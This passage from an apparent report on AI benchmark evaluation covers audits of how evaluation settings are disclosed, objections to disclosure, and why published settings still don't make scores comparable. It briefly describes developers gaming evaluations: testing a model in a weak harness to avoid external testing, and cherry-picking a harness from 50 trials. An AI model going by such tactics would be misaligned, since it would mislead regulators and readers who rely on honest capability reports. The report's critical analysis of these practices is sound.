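These figures cover only what reached the database. Reuel and colleagues gather results from evaluation software, leaderboards and volunteers, so they may have missed a setting that a developer mentioned only in a long appendix. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% could also mean that the source formats have no place to record the setting. The audit is therefore strong evidence that readers can't easily look these settings up, but weaker evidence that developers never publish them.

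Moghadasi and Ghaderi read only twelve benchmark papers, along with their code repositories, and scored each paper's disclosure on a scale from 0 to 1. The eight that introduced agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four that introduced older, single-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent benchmark papers gave the cost of its runs or a digest of its test environment. Only two of the twelve papers fully described the model's settings.

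One person scored everything in a single pass, and some scores were judgment calls. The original SWE-bench paper got zero in the harness field because it tested models without an agent, but another auditor might have marked the field as not applicable. The full text of two agent papers failed to load, so the auditor used their abstracts and code repositories, which may have lowered their scores. The audit also covers papers that introduce benchmarks rather than the reports companies publish with new models.

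Publishing code is more common than publishing records of the runs. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research. Code was available for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

Missing details would matter less if several groups tested each model and agreed, but Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 181 groups of results, more than one organisation had reported the same metric, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for random variation, so chance explains some of the disagreement, but readers can't tell how much without the settings.

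### Objections to disclosure

Companies may regard their harnesses as trade secrets, and Zhang and colleagues note that vendors have strong commercial reasons to make their harnesses different from their competitors'. But most of the nine items, such as the step limit, the number of runs and whether the harness retains reasoning, would tell a rival little that is useful. The sensitive part is usually the exact wording of prompts and tool descriptions, and a company can publish a hash of that text instead. A hash, like the container digest, is a code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept a hash in place of the full system prompt.

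A hash lets a company later show an auditor who has seen the file that it used the same prompt for two scores or hasn't changed the prompt since the test. Ordinary readers can't learn what the prompt contains from the hash. But a hash hides a file's contents only if they are hard to guess. If the file holds just a few settings, an outsider can hash every combination until one matches, so the company should add a long random string to the file before hashing it.

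Transcripts can leak test items. ARC Prize does not turn on web search for its tests, partly because a search could reveal hidden games, and it requires model providers not to retain the test data. Publishing transcripts of those games would defeat these precautions. Redaction is enough when only some details are sensitive. *RECLAIM*, for example, removes file paths and identifiers from the transcripts it publishes. But redaction can't protect a game in which every frame is part of the puzzle. For such tests, an evaluator can publish transcripts of public tasks and let auditors read the rest.

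Some details are dangerous to publish, such as a method for getting past a model's safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers leave these out of the public report if they share them with an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from it. Readers must then trust the third party's judgment that the elicitation was good enough, and they still can't compare the score with another one themselves.

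The European code provides for outside evaluators with this kind of access. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, unless they can't find a qualified evaluator or the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Similar safety depends partly on comparable benchmark performance, which depends on the harness. A company that tested its new model in a weak harness could make it look no more capable than the older one, and so avoid the external test that might have exposed the weak harness.

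The last objection is cost. Recording the settings takes little work because the harness already has most of them in its configuration and could export them automatically. Extra runs cost more. To check whether the harness matters, Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in at least two harnesses, on the same tasks and under the same limits. In their own study, running GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 in the Minimal and Full harnesses, with 100 tasks and two runs each, cost $91.

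| | Minimal | Full | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 63.5% | 8.5 points |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 points |

The Full harness raises scores by an average of 10.75 points. At the median noise level that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, the standard error of that gain is about 2.4 points, so even this small test would detect the effect. The order of the models also reverses, but that is much less certain, because the difference between their gains is 4.5 points with a standard error of about 4.7. A small test can therefore show that the harness matters a great deal, but it often can't show which model benefits more.

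This check is expensive on some benchmarks. At list prices, producing Astra's two scores at maximum effort cost $43,430, so adding a second model of similar cost would bring the total to about $87,000. An evaluator with less money could run the check on a random subset of the tasks, but the results would be noisier.

### Why disclosure doesn't make scores comparable

Even if the makers of the hypothetical models A and B each published all nine items, readers still couldn't tell which model is better. They would know that A had the better tools, but nobody has run B with those tools.

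Once TNW had pointed out that Astra and Sol were tested with different harnesses, readers could use Astra's Standard score for the comparison instead, because ARC Prize had published it. Gemini 4 Carbon has no published Standard score, so even if its one result were clearly labeled, readers would learn only that they shouldn't compare it with Sol's.

A developer can also disclose its harness fully after choosing it in a biased way. It could try 50 harnesses on the test tasks, pick the one in which its own model does best, and describe that harness completely and truthfully. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure alone may not solve this problem. If the developer also reports the 50 trials, readers will know that the score is probably too high, but they can't calculate by how much without a new test on held-out tasks.

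Two evaluations that report the same settings may still have run under different conditions. For example, both evaluators may report that they retained reasoning, while one provider's API silently drops it after an error. If both publish their transcripts and code, another researcher can look for such faults. If the reported settings differ, that researcher can also see which combination of model and harness hasn't been tested and run it.
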